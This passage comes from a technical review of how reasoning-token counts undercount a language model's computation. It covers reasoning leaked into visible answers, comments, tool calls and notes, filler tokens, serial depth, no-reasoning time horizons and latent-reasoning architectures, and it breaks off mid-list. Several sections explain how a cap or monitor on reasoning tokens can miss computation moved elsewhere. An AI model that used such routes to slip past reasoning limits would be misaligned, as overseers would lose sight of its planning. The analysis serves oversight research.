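*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when it compared equal numbers of solutions instead of equal numbers of tokens. Models that were given their previous solutions did worse than models that started from scratch each time. Selecting among the sequential method's solutions did not close the gap. The longer input did not explain the gap either, because adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a question did not lower accuracy.

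The most likely cause was that the models explored less. They wrote much shorter traces when they could see an earlier solution, and their new solutions resembled the old ones. On a mathematics problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B gave nearly the same wrong argument for 147 twice in a row. Counting tokens would reveal the shorter traces, but not the repetition.

Whether several short traces can replace one long trace also depends on the problem. If a calculation has 100 steps and each depends on the one before, ten traces that each stop after ten steps can't finish it. *Let Me Think!* (2025) proves that for some graph problems, matching one long trace can take exponentially many short ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on tasks that require carrying out many steps in order. Voting over answers that Gemma 3 gave without reasoning improved its results only slightly,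 and far less than letting it reason with the same number of tokens.

When short attempts can reach a solution, parallel sampling may replace reasoning tokens. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt that used reasoning with eight that did not, using public tests to choose among the eight. On the coding benchmark MBPP+, the eight attempts took less than half the time and energy, and their accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the single attempt's. They were 1.3 points more accurate on LiveCodeBench and 1.3 points less accurate on HumanEval+. A cap on reasoning tokens would not limit the eight attempts, since they use none.

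McFadyen and colleagues made the broadest comparison, dividing a fixed total budget among one, two, five or ten attempts. The results for six leading models, averaged, were:

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Total tokens at which ten became better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
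| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

A task counts as solved if any attempt solves it, so these percentages are what a perfect selector would achieve. Ten attempts helped most on the medical and expert questions, where a model needs no tools and can start again with little compute. On the other three benchmarks, each attempt needed a large budget to make progress, so splitting the total budget helped only near its upper limit.

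Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget across parallel attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with ten shorter ones, even at the full budget of 10 million tokens. That result comes from only 12 problems, but newer models also tended to gain less from parallel attempts on the other four benchmarks.

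## Reasoning written in the visible answer

The reasoning-token count also misses any reasoning that a model writes outside the marked-off trace. The markers are ordinary tokens, and a standard model does the same computation inside and outside the trace. Later tokens can draw on text from either place, so a model that works through a problem in its answer can use those steps as it would use steps in a trace.

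Suppose a model with 10 billion active parameters gets the same problem twice. The first time, it writes 8,000 reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer. The second time, with reasoning turned off, it writes a 6,000-token answer in which it tries one approach, finds a mistake and switches to another. At two FLOPs per active parameter for each token, the first run takes 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and the second 1.2 × 10¹⁴. The computation falls by about 30 percent, while the reasoning-token count falls from 8,000 to zero. A cap of 1,000 reasoning tokens would cut the first run short and have no effect on the second.

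### Skipping the trace

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, tested how well a reasoning model does without a trace. Their main model, with 32 billion parameters, had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. They filled the marked span in advance with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking.", and the model went straight to a step-by-step solution. On two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, it was about as accurate as with a full trace and used less than a third as many tokens. On most of the other mathematics and coding problems, a single attempt without a trace was less accurate.

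A further comparison gave both methods the same limit on total tokens and forced a final answer when the model reached it. With a limit of 700 tokens on problems from AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3 percent without a reasoning trace and 28.9 percent with one. With about 3,500 tokens, the model generally did better with a trace when it had a single attempt at each problem.

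Tight token limits put reasoning traces at a disadvantage because the model often runs out of tokens before it finishes. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured this with Qwen3-8B, a model whose reasoning users can turn on or off. On the 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with at most 512 tokens of output, the model solved 93.1 percent with reasoning off and 56.9 percent with reasoning on. With reasoning on, only 37.4 percent of responses finished within the limit, but 99.0 percent of those were correct, compared with 31.8 percent of the responses that were cut off. The finished responses probably came from easier problems, but truncation still explains most of the gap.

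When Nie and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, the two modes were about equally accurate. The model averaged 744 tokens with reasoning on and 153 with it off, so a short worked solution did about as well as a trace several times as long. A trace helps more on harder problems. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* found this at larger budgets, and *AdaptThink* (2025), which allowed 16,000 tokens, found that reasoning helped notably only on challenging problems.

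### When the answer grows

If reasoning moves into the answer, the answer should get longer when the trace is missing. Ma and colleagues saw signs of this on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Skipping the trace hardly reduced the total number of tokens, so the visible answer must have become nearly as long as a trace and answer together.

Two studies by the same research group, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, report results on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition for models with and without a marked trace:

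| Model | Marked trace | Average output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 1,729 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | No | 4,062 | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | No | 9,932 | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Yes | 11,395 | 63.3% |

Alibaba released Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a non-reasoning model, so its reasoning-token count is always zero. Yet it matched the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and wrote almost as much text. The four rows differ in training and partly in size, so they don't isolate the effect of the markers.

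*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* also includes a closer comparison, between versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. Training on reasoning traces changed how the model wrote when it was supposed to answer directly. A version trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens on MATH500 and solved 53.1 percent of the problems. Another, trained on a mixture of direct answers and reasoning traces, averaged 2,971 tokens with reasoning off and solved 77.4 percent.

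Reinforcement learning can increase this effect, which two research groups call thinking leakage. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with an empty trace already in place and rewarded correct answers. On 90 competition problems, accuracy rose from 17 to 43 percent. The average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens while the marked span stayed empty, and expressions of reconsideration, such as "wait" and "let me check", increased from 1.3 to 13 per response.

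Answers could have become longer and better for separate reasons, so Zhu and colleagues found the part of the network's internal activity that differs most between reasoning on and reasoning off, and reset it to its values in the original model. This removed 75 percent of the improvement. In another test, they exaggerated the changes that training had made to the weights. The model then wrote the marker that closes a trace in up to 51 percent of responses, although it had never opened one. The marker typically appeared 91 percent of the way through, almost exactly where it appears with reasoning on, which suggests that the model had moved its usual trace into the answer.

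Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, reached a similar conclusion with three models and three training methods. In nine trained versions that improved with reasoning off, 42 to 79 percent of the improvement depended on a shift toward the model's own reasoning mode. The rest may reflect better direct answers, or leakage that their method did not capture.

Commercial models also reason in their answers. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning off or at its minimum. They used GPT-5.5 to check whether the text before each final answer contained a step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. It found such a step in about 5 percent of responses to yes-or-no questions, 46 percent of responses to multiple-choice questions, and nearly all responses to mathematics problems without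 answer options.

The form of a question affects how often a model shows its reasoning, even when the problem stays the same. For example, one problem gives the diagonal of a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. The model can be asked to find the rectangle's area, to choose it from four options or to say whether 50 is correct. When Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of numerical problems in these three forms, Qwen3-32B showed its reasoning in 90, 87 and 37 percent of responses respectively.

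The models were also told to give only the final answer. On the open-ended problems, 62 percent of responses still contained a step of inference. Average accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points in the five models whose reasoning could be turned off completely, which suggests the visible steps had been helping.

Answers don't always get longer when reasoning is off. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) studied instruction-following tasks, in which a response has to meet stated requirements. For all but the smallest Qwen3 model, the typical answer was about as long with reasoning off as with it on. These tasks may need less intermediate work than a competition problem.

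### Comments, tool calls and notes

An agent can also reason outside its trace and final answer. A coding agent can compare three designs in a comment at the top of a file before writing the code. It can put a calculation in the arguments of a tool call, or explain to another agent why it rejected a plan. The model can use all of this text when generating later tokens, just as it can use a trace.

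Notes carry reasoning from one step to the next. *The Reasoning Tax*, the study of reasoning costs discussed earlier, gives a formula for an agent that keeps everything it writes:

Iₖ = I₀ + G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ₋₁

Here I₀ is the length of the original prompt, Gⱼ is the number of tokens the agent generates at step j, and Iₖ is the length of its input at step k. An agent that writes 500 tokens of notes at each step will have 4,500 tokens of notes to read at the tenth step. It may need only a short trace at that step because it did most of the reasoning earlier, and the notes now count as input.

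Saved traces have the same effect. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 models by default reread any available reasoning from earlier turns. A count for the latest turn leaves out the earlier reasoning the model relies on, so a fair total has to cover the whole conversation.

Tool calls can also start a search outside the network. A model could find the best of the ten-switch antenna's 1,024 settings by writing a short program, perhaps 60 tokens long, that measures and compares them all. Neither the reasoning-token count nor a count of all output would reflect the number of comparisons.

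### How much text the count usually covers

On many benchmarks, reasoning tokens make up nearly everything a model writes. *The Reasoning Tax* calculated their share of the total cost of a run, including the prompt and the answer, and found a median of 94.7 percent. Reasoning and answer tokens cost the same, and excluding the prompt can only raise the share, so reasoning made up at least 94.7 percent of the generated tokens in the median run, or about 18 reasoning tokens for every answer token.

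But most of these benchmarks ask for short answers, such as a number or a choice from a list. Reasoning was a smaller share of the output when the model reasoned at low effort or gave long answers. On Artificial Analysis's index, which covers a wider range of work, reasoning was well under half of GPT-5.6 Sol's output at medium effort.

The study also compared versions of Grok 4.20 with and without reasoning on an instruction-following benchmark. The version without reasoning produced 870,000 output tokens, compared with 48,000 for the version with reasoning. The study excluded this pair from its averages because a malfunction, such as endless repetition, probably caused the difference. A monitor that counted only reasoning tokens would have missed the extra output.

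Effort settings don't correspond exactly to the marked span either. Anthropic's setting works even when reasoning is off, and a lower level leads to fewer and shorter tool calls. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that at higher effort the model reads more files, runs more tests and checks its work more before returning to the user. OpenAI's setting guides reasoning, but its newer models can also write visible text before reasoning and between periods of it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) cautions that even the lightest reasoning settings don't trigger comparable amounts of computation across providers.

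### Checking a hidden count

Anyone with the right tokenizer can count the tokens in a visible answer, but only the provider can see a hidden trace. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows a response from OpenAI's o4-mini with 326 answer tokens and a reported 2,624 reasoning tokens. The customer pays for both but has to trust the provider's count of the reasoning tokens.

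An earlier auditing method, CoIn, has the provider build a cryptographic record of the hidden tokens, which an auditor can query. Wang, Sun and colleagues object that this offers little assurance when the provider controls the whole process and can choose what to reveal. CoIn also fails to detect padding made of repeated reasoning.

PALACE is a method that trains a small language model to estimate the length of a reasoning trace from the question and the answer. In tests on traces from DeepSeek models, whose true lengths were known, 64 percent of its estimates on mathematics were within a third of the true length. That is too imprecise to verify a single count, though errors may partly cancel over many requests. PALACE also needs the provider to supply genuine traces for training, so it still requires trusting the provider.

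These methods look for inflated counts, because a company that charges by the token can profit from reporting too many. If a safety rule capped reasoning tokens, the company would have a reason to report too few. An auditor would then also have to check whether the model had done some of its reasoning elsewhere.

### Counting all output

The obvious fix is to count every token the model generates. In the example at the start of this section, the totals would be 8,500 and 6,000, and their ratio is close to that of the computation in the two runs. Moving a step from the trace to the answer, a code comment or a note would no longer lower the count. Providers already limit total output, and usage limits in Anthropic's Claude app also cover the prompts and files that the model reads.

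Counting visible tokens along with reasoning tokens clearly gives a better measure of computation. It works less well as a measure of search, because some tasks require a lot of text. A model that translates a long contract into 6,000 tokens of French would get the same count as a model that used 6,000 tokens to try two approaches to a problem. The translation involves some choices of wording, but probably far less comparison of alternative plans. A strict cap on total tokens would stop the translation halfway, yet leave a model plenty of tokens to search for a harmful plan that it could state in one sentence.

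Under a total limit, a longer trace also leaves fewer tokens for the answer, which lowered accuracy in Nie and colleagues' experiments. They reduced the problem by giving the trace and the answer separate limits. When a trace reached its limit, the model read the unfinished trace and wrote an answer separately. With a version of this method that allowed 4,096 tokens for the trace, the model solved 74.0 percent of the problems on MATH-500, compared with 71.0 percent when the trace and answer shared that limit.

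Setting a separate token budget for the answer could also limit the reasoning written there, provided the answer is short. Nie and colleagues allowed 128 tokens for the answer on GSM8K, which leaves little room to start over. A budget large enough for a software module or a legal brief would leave room for thousands of tokens of reasoning.

Another option is to judge the text by its content, as Lei and colleagues did using GPT-5.5. Five people who labeled a sample of the same texts agreed with GPT-5.5's judgments 98.8 percent of the time on average. But those judgments covered only whether a response contained any inference, not how many tokens the inference took up. In some work, the reasoning can't be separated from the answer. In a mathematical proof, for example, the steps that lead the model to the conclusion may be the same steps the user asked to see.

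## How much computation can happen without reasoning tokens

A model also does a good deal of computation before it writes anything, and counting its output doesn't measure that computation. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the total can be very large, but only a limited number of steps can each build on the result of the one before.

### Why long chains of steps need text

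A transformer keeps a separate internal state for each token and updates it layer by layer. At each layer, attention lets a token's state draw on the previous layer's output for that token and all earlier ones. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but not from a late layer back to an early one. In a 60-layer network, a result that first appears at layer 50 can directly influence only the ten layers above it, at that token or any later one. It can reach layer 1 only through a written token, which the software feeds into the bottom of the network on the next pass.

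This restricts some kinds of calculation much more than others. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but most of them can happen at the same time. Adding the numbers in pairs leaves 512 sums, adding those in pairs leaves 256, and after ten rounds only the total is left. A transformer can do a huge amount of this parallel work in a single pass. If a calculation has 1,023 steps and each one needs the result of the step before, the work is serial and extra hardware doesn't help. The number of layers limits how much serial work fits into one pass.

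Writing tokens removes the limit, because each one starts another pass from layer 1. With 5,000 reasoning tokens, the longest possible chain of sequential steps is roughly 5,000 times as long as with one. So if a task needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to write something before it answers. This is the strongest argument for the first premise, that the counted tokens cover nearly all of the run-time computation, because it depends on the structure of the network rather than on how models behave.

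### Measuring the longest chain

Counting layers is a crude way to state the limit, since researchers can disagree about what a layer is. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a measure from complexity theory instead. A circuit breaks a calculation down into simple operations, called gates, with wires carrying numbers from one to the next. They allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by addition, multiplication or taking the larger or smaller. The other applies a reasonably smooth function, or one made of smooth pieces, to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, and the depth of a network f is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same thing:

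Depth(f) = minimum over circuits C of (longest path in C)

The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the number of network parameters. Otherwise, a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a circuit, and it could make a long calculation look shallow.

To measure a model's opaque serial depth, someone first marks the points in its computation that people can read. For an ordinary language model, these are the input and output tokens. The depth is the longest chain of gates between one readable point and the next. For a standard transformer, this is the depth of a single forward pass at the longest context the model accepts, and it stays the same however long the reasoning trace becomes.

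Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The depth is 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and applies ReLU (1). The depth is 4.
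- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2). The depth is 3.

The network has a depth of 9, although it performs 47 operations. Widening both hidden layers from 4 units to 1,024 raises the operation count to about 2.1 million but the depth only to 25, because adding 1,024 products takes ten rounds, compared with two rounds for four products.

The same method gives a depth of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. Of these, 52 attend only to nearby tokens and have a depth of 185 each, or 9,620 together. The other ten attend to the whole context and have a depth of 199 each at the maximum of 128,000 tokens, which adds 1,990. Reading in a token and producing the next one adds the remaining 52. The smallest model in the family, Gemma 3 1B, has a depth of 4,490. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times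 the depth, so depth grows far more slowly than the computation per token.

These figures are upper bounds because Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one circuit that works, and a shallower one may exist. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable. They also wrote a program to automate the calculation, and its results are about 28 percent higher than those they calculated by hand. The program gives a depth of 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, almost three times the 4,096 it gives for a mixture-of-experts design with 11.4 billion active parameters, even though the two use roughly the same number of FLOPs per token. Part of the reason is that Gemma has 48 layers and the mixture-of-experts design has 28.

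### A second definition

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, keep the idea but change what counts as a step. One of their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, as long as the result fits into 32 bits, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer, they give this approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

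Width is the number of values in a token's internal state, context is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from sums, as in the pairwise addition above. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole context and that the rest of the network has typical proportions.

A model might have 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 8,192 is 13 and that of 131,072 is 17, so each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the context adds 60 to the depth, doubling the width adds 240, and doubling the number of layers adds 5,160. If the model writes 10,000 reasoning tokens, its longest possible chain has about 52 million steps, but at most 5,160 of them fall between one token and the next.

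Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,490 under the first definition and 1,954 under the second. Under the second definition, one gate can multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the products and apply ReLU, which takes three gates in a row under the first. Since Gemma's activations have 16 bits, two of them also fit into one 32-bit value, which saves a round in many sums. By the approximation, Gemma 3 27B would have a depth of about 5,300 instead of 11,662. Depth is therefore useful for comparing models measured in the same way, but a depth of 5,160 gates does not amount to 5,160 steps of reasoning, because one ordinary sum over the model's width uses 13 of those gates.

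The definitions also differ on what interrupts a chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgment and suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. Sheffield and colleagues go by how the model was built. They count text as an interruption if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if nobody has since enlarged the set of tokens or trained the model to use them as a code for something else. A trace that becomes garbled during reinforcement learning still counts under this rule. The depth can therefore be calculated before training starts, but it gives little indication of how readable the trace will be.

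Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many has about twice the depth. They estimate that continuing to scale standard transformers would increase depth by about 22 percent a year. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Companies rarely publish the depth of closed models, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, which may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

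### What models can do in one pass

Depth limits how much serial work a network can do, but the network may do much less than that limit allows. Researchers can test this directly by making models answer immediately. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, did so on a large set of tasks and reported the results as time horizons. It fitted a curve to a model's success rate on tasks that take people different lengths of time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model succeeds half the time.

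For GPT-5.5, the horizon without written reasoning was 3.0 minutes (95 percent interval 0.84 to 62 minutes). In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applied the method to OpenAI's next major model ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought). The main estimate uses 31 benchmarks with very short answers, so that the model can't work through the problem in its reply. Astra was told to give the final answer as its first token, without planning or checking, and used no reasoning tokens.

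The method partly broke down for Astra, which scored at least 98 percent on ten benchmarks and left too few failures to fit the curve properly. The fit put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Adding only three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, gave a median of 43 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had saturated gave 9 minutes. Overall, they judge that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

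A commenter objected that the imaginary failures were an assumption, not data, and the researchers agreed that the approach isn't very principled. The 80 percent horizon, the length of tasks that Astra completes four times out of five, depends much less on this approach. Its point estimate is only 1 to 1.5 minutes with or without the imaginary benchmarks.

The individual scores need no curve at all. These are percentages of questions answered correctly without written reasoning:

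| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups in which each result leads to the next | 63 | 100 |
| Colored-grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Harder colored-grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

Without reasoning tokens, Astra correctly followed every chain of up to ten lookups, so it did those serial steps inside the network. Its weak results on Sudoku and KenKen suggest that it still needs reasoning tokens for puzzles that take many rounds of deduction.

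*Think Fast* used models released between 2019 and April 2026 to predict that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably passed 7 minutes, and perhaps 30 minutes, within months. The size of the jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra is uncertain because the intervals around their estimates overlap. If the central estimates are right, the horizon grew by a factor of 5 to 13, which is more than a doubling or tripling of depth would produce if the two were proportional.

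They need not be proportional, because human time is a poor measure of serial steps. Sixteen benchmarks each gave a usable horizon for Astra on their own, ranging from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage from an agent's actions. A person may need hours to read a long record that a transformer processes all at once, while even a small KenKen grid requires deductions that depend on earlier ones.

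### Tokens without content

Filler tokens help distinguish parallel computation from serial computation. They are tokens with no useful content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. Each gives the network another position at which to compute, but because the filler text is fixed in advance, it can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. Filler therefore lets the network do more in parallel while leaving the serial depth of the computation almost unchanged.

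Early models couldn't use filler tokens, but later ones can. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites experiments in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly, and cautions that larger models might differ. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems and required an immediate answer. Accuracy was 45 percent without filler and 51 percent with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well, and so did repeating the problem five times.

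In response to a commenter, Greenblatt tested whether the gain came from the prompt encouraging the model. Accuracy stayed at 46 percent when the prompt promised filler but contained none, and was 50 percent when it contained filler but didn't explain it, so the gain came from the extra positions. Filler does not always help. On generated arithmetic problems, it raised the accuracy of Opus 4.5 from 47 to 59 percent but lowered that of Gemini 3 Pro from 53 to 32 percent. GPT-6 Astra gained about 12 points on competition mathematics with 500 filler numbers, but lost 14 points on a test of strategic reasoning with only ten.

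Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens inside two open models at these positions. On one task, a system of equations in which each value depends on the one before, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent. They converted the network's internal states into predicted tokens and found intermediate values of the calculation at the positions of the dots.

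To check whether the model used those values, they took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value, and copied the internal states at the dots from one problem into the other. The answer to the problem they copied from rose from around 236th to 15th among the model's predictions. It became the model's answer in 6 percent of cases, and the model's answer changed in about a third. So the states at the dots influence the result but don't determine it alone.

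Although the equations look like serial work, the dots seem to give the model more room to carry out a chain of steps that already fits into its layers, rather than lengthening the chain. Brauer and colleagues compared filler with a written solution. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it down. With filler, the values formed in the same order as when the model answered at once, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers, but they were spread over many positions. Greenblatt likewise notes that filler can help with very serial problems without overcoming the limit set by the number of layers.

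Whether a token count reflects the extra computation from filler depends on where the filler is. Filler in a prompt counts as input, so a hundred dots add about 7.4 × 10¹² FLOPs in DeepSeek V3, at 37 billion active parameters per token, while the reasoning-token count stays at zero. If the model writes the filler itself, a token count does reflect the extra computation. Brauer and colleagues showed examples of filler to Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, and told it not to reason in words. In the attempts where it complied, writing 25 numbers raised its accuracy on the equations from 29 to 46 percent. A reader would see only counting in that output, so here the number of tokens is a better sign of computation than their content.

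### What a limit on depth does not limit

The depth argument sets a minimum for the number of tokens. A calculation with an unavoidable depth of one million needs at least 194 passes through a model whose depth is 5,160. The practical minimum is higher because each token carries little information back to the first layer. In Gemma 3, which has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the limit is 18 bits per token, so a calculation with long intermediate results needs many tokens. The argument sets no maximum, so a trace of 10,000 tokens might contain a chain of millions of steps or the same short check repeated many times. The necessary tokens can also be outside the trace, so the argument is a better reason to count all output tokens than to count only reasoning tokens.

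A network can store both facts and methods, and retrieving a stored fact takes few steps, so depth does not measure how much the network knows. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one after another takes 999 dependent steps, but a network that has learned the formula n(n + 1)/2 needs only an addition, a multiplication and a halving. The depth a network needs for a problem depends on the shallowest method it has learned, and an observer who knows only the obvious method will overestimate that depth.

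Training can also teach a model to carry out several steps of a trace within one forward pass, as in work that Sheffield and colleagues describe. This shortens the trace without making the network deeper, because the model uses more of the depth it already had. Depth can also be wasted. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 steps of the longest chain come from repeatedly rescaling sets of 16 numbers, with no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues regard the resulting high score as a flaw in their definition, since that rescaling can't do sophisticated reasoning.

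For optimization, the most serious gap is that a wide search takes little depth. Suppose a network can score all 1,024 settings of the ten-switch antenna in parallel. Comparing the scores in pairs then finds the best setting in ten rounds, which is 10 bits of optimization for ten extra steps of depth. A million candidates would take only 20 steps. Parallel computation, rather than serial depth, limits this kind of search. Each further bit doubles the parallel computation needed, so a finite network could not compare a trillion plans this way.

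A search can't be flattened like this if each attempt depends on the result of the last one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a 1987 result about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of planning in which each action changes the situation for the next. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem can't solve such planning problems in general. This suggests that a transformer would struggle to do much planning in one pass. But the result is about how difficulty grows with size, so it doesn't show that any particular plan is beyond a depth of 5,160. It is also about solving every case, and a trained model may only need to solve familiar ones.

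As models improve at answering immediately, the trace also accounts for less of what they achieve. If the baseline is each model's average success rate on competition mathematics without a trace, a correct answer counts as 1.4 bits of optimization for GPT-5.5 but only 0.4 for Astra. A trace of the same length would therefore typically add less for Astra on these problems, because it already solves most of them without one.

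## Architectures that reason in continuous states

In a standard transformer, a result from a late layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. Several newer designs can send it back as a continuous state, the list of numbers the network holds internally at each position. Researchers call this latent reasoning. A token in Gemma 3 carries at most 18 bits, while a state of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold up to 32,768 bits. The designs put their extra computation in different places, so a token count captures more of that computation in some designs than in others.

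### Coconut

Hao and colleagues proposed Coconut in 2024. It replaces some or all of a written reasoning trace with states:

1. The network reads the question, and its last layer produces a state.
2. A standard model would use this state to pick a token. Coconut feeds the state itself back in as the next input.
3. The network runs again and produces another state, and so on for a set number of latent steps.
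4. The model then writes any remaining reasoning and the answer as ordinary text.

Each latent step takes a forward pass, just as a token does, but produces no text to count. Suppose a model with 10 billion active parameters takes 50 latent steps and writes a 10-token answer. It uses about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOPs, a sixth of them on the answer, but its reasoning-token count is zero. A provider could correct for this by reporting latent steps along with tokens, since a step and a token take about the same compute.

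Even then, the number of steps might understate how much the model searches. A model that reasons in text to find a route on a map has to name one junction after another. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) cites a theoretical result that a single continuous state can represent several frontiers of such a search at once. One latent step could then extend many routes.

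Experiments have been less encouraging. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on four sets of mathematics problems with written solutions. They cut each solution into three parts and replaced one more part with latent steps at each stage of training. The percentages of correct answers were:

| How the model reasoned | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA | AQuA |
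|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely in text | 44.7 | 14.4 | 59.9 | 38.2 |
| One part latent | 26.0 | 9.3 | 46.6 | 32.1 |
| Two parts latent | 19.4 | 6.8 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| Entirely latent | 13.6 | 10.1 | 45.2 | 35.0 |
| Not at all | 14.0 | 12.4 | 49.9 | 40.7 |

The model with entirely latent reasoning did no better on any of the four sets than a model trained to answer immediately. The latent steps used computation without improving the answers, so counting them would overstate how much the model optimized.

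Fahes and colleagues blame a mismatch with the model's earlier training on text. The model's final states differ from the inputs it was trained on, and each further latent step increases the difference. They cite earlier experiments in which more latent steps lowered accuracy and made training unstable. When they converted the states into their most likely tokens, they got repetitive text they could not interpret. Their method uses continuous inputs only during training, has the model reason in ordinary text afterward, and reached 49.3 percent on GSM8K.

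### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it emits a token. Raschka explains the idea with Nanbeige 4.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters that came out in July 2026. Each token passes through 22 layers, and the resulting state passes through the same 22 again before the model picks the next token, so the model runs 44 layers but stores weights for only 22.

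This saves memory but not computation, because the second pass takes as much computation as 22 additional layers would. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass helped only slightly and made training slower and less stable. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer passes.

The simple formula for FLOPs counts each active parameter once per token, which gives too low an estimate for these models. The looped weights must be counted once per pass. If the number of passes is fixed, a trace twice as long still takes about twice the computation, so token counts remain useful for comparing traces from the same model.

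Some looped models vary the number of passes per token, so tokens in the same trace can take different amounts of computation. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, a small learned router gives each token one, two or three passes. Ouro has a gate meant to let some tokens stop early, though Raschka notes that the released software runs all four passes anyway.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model called Huginn that lets its user choose the number of loops. It has 3.5 billion parameters and works as follows:

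1. Two initial layers turn the text into states.
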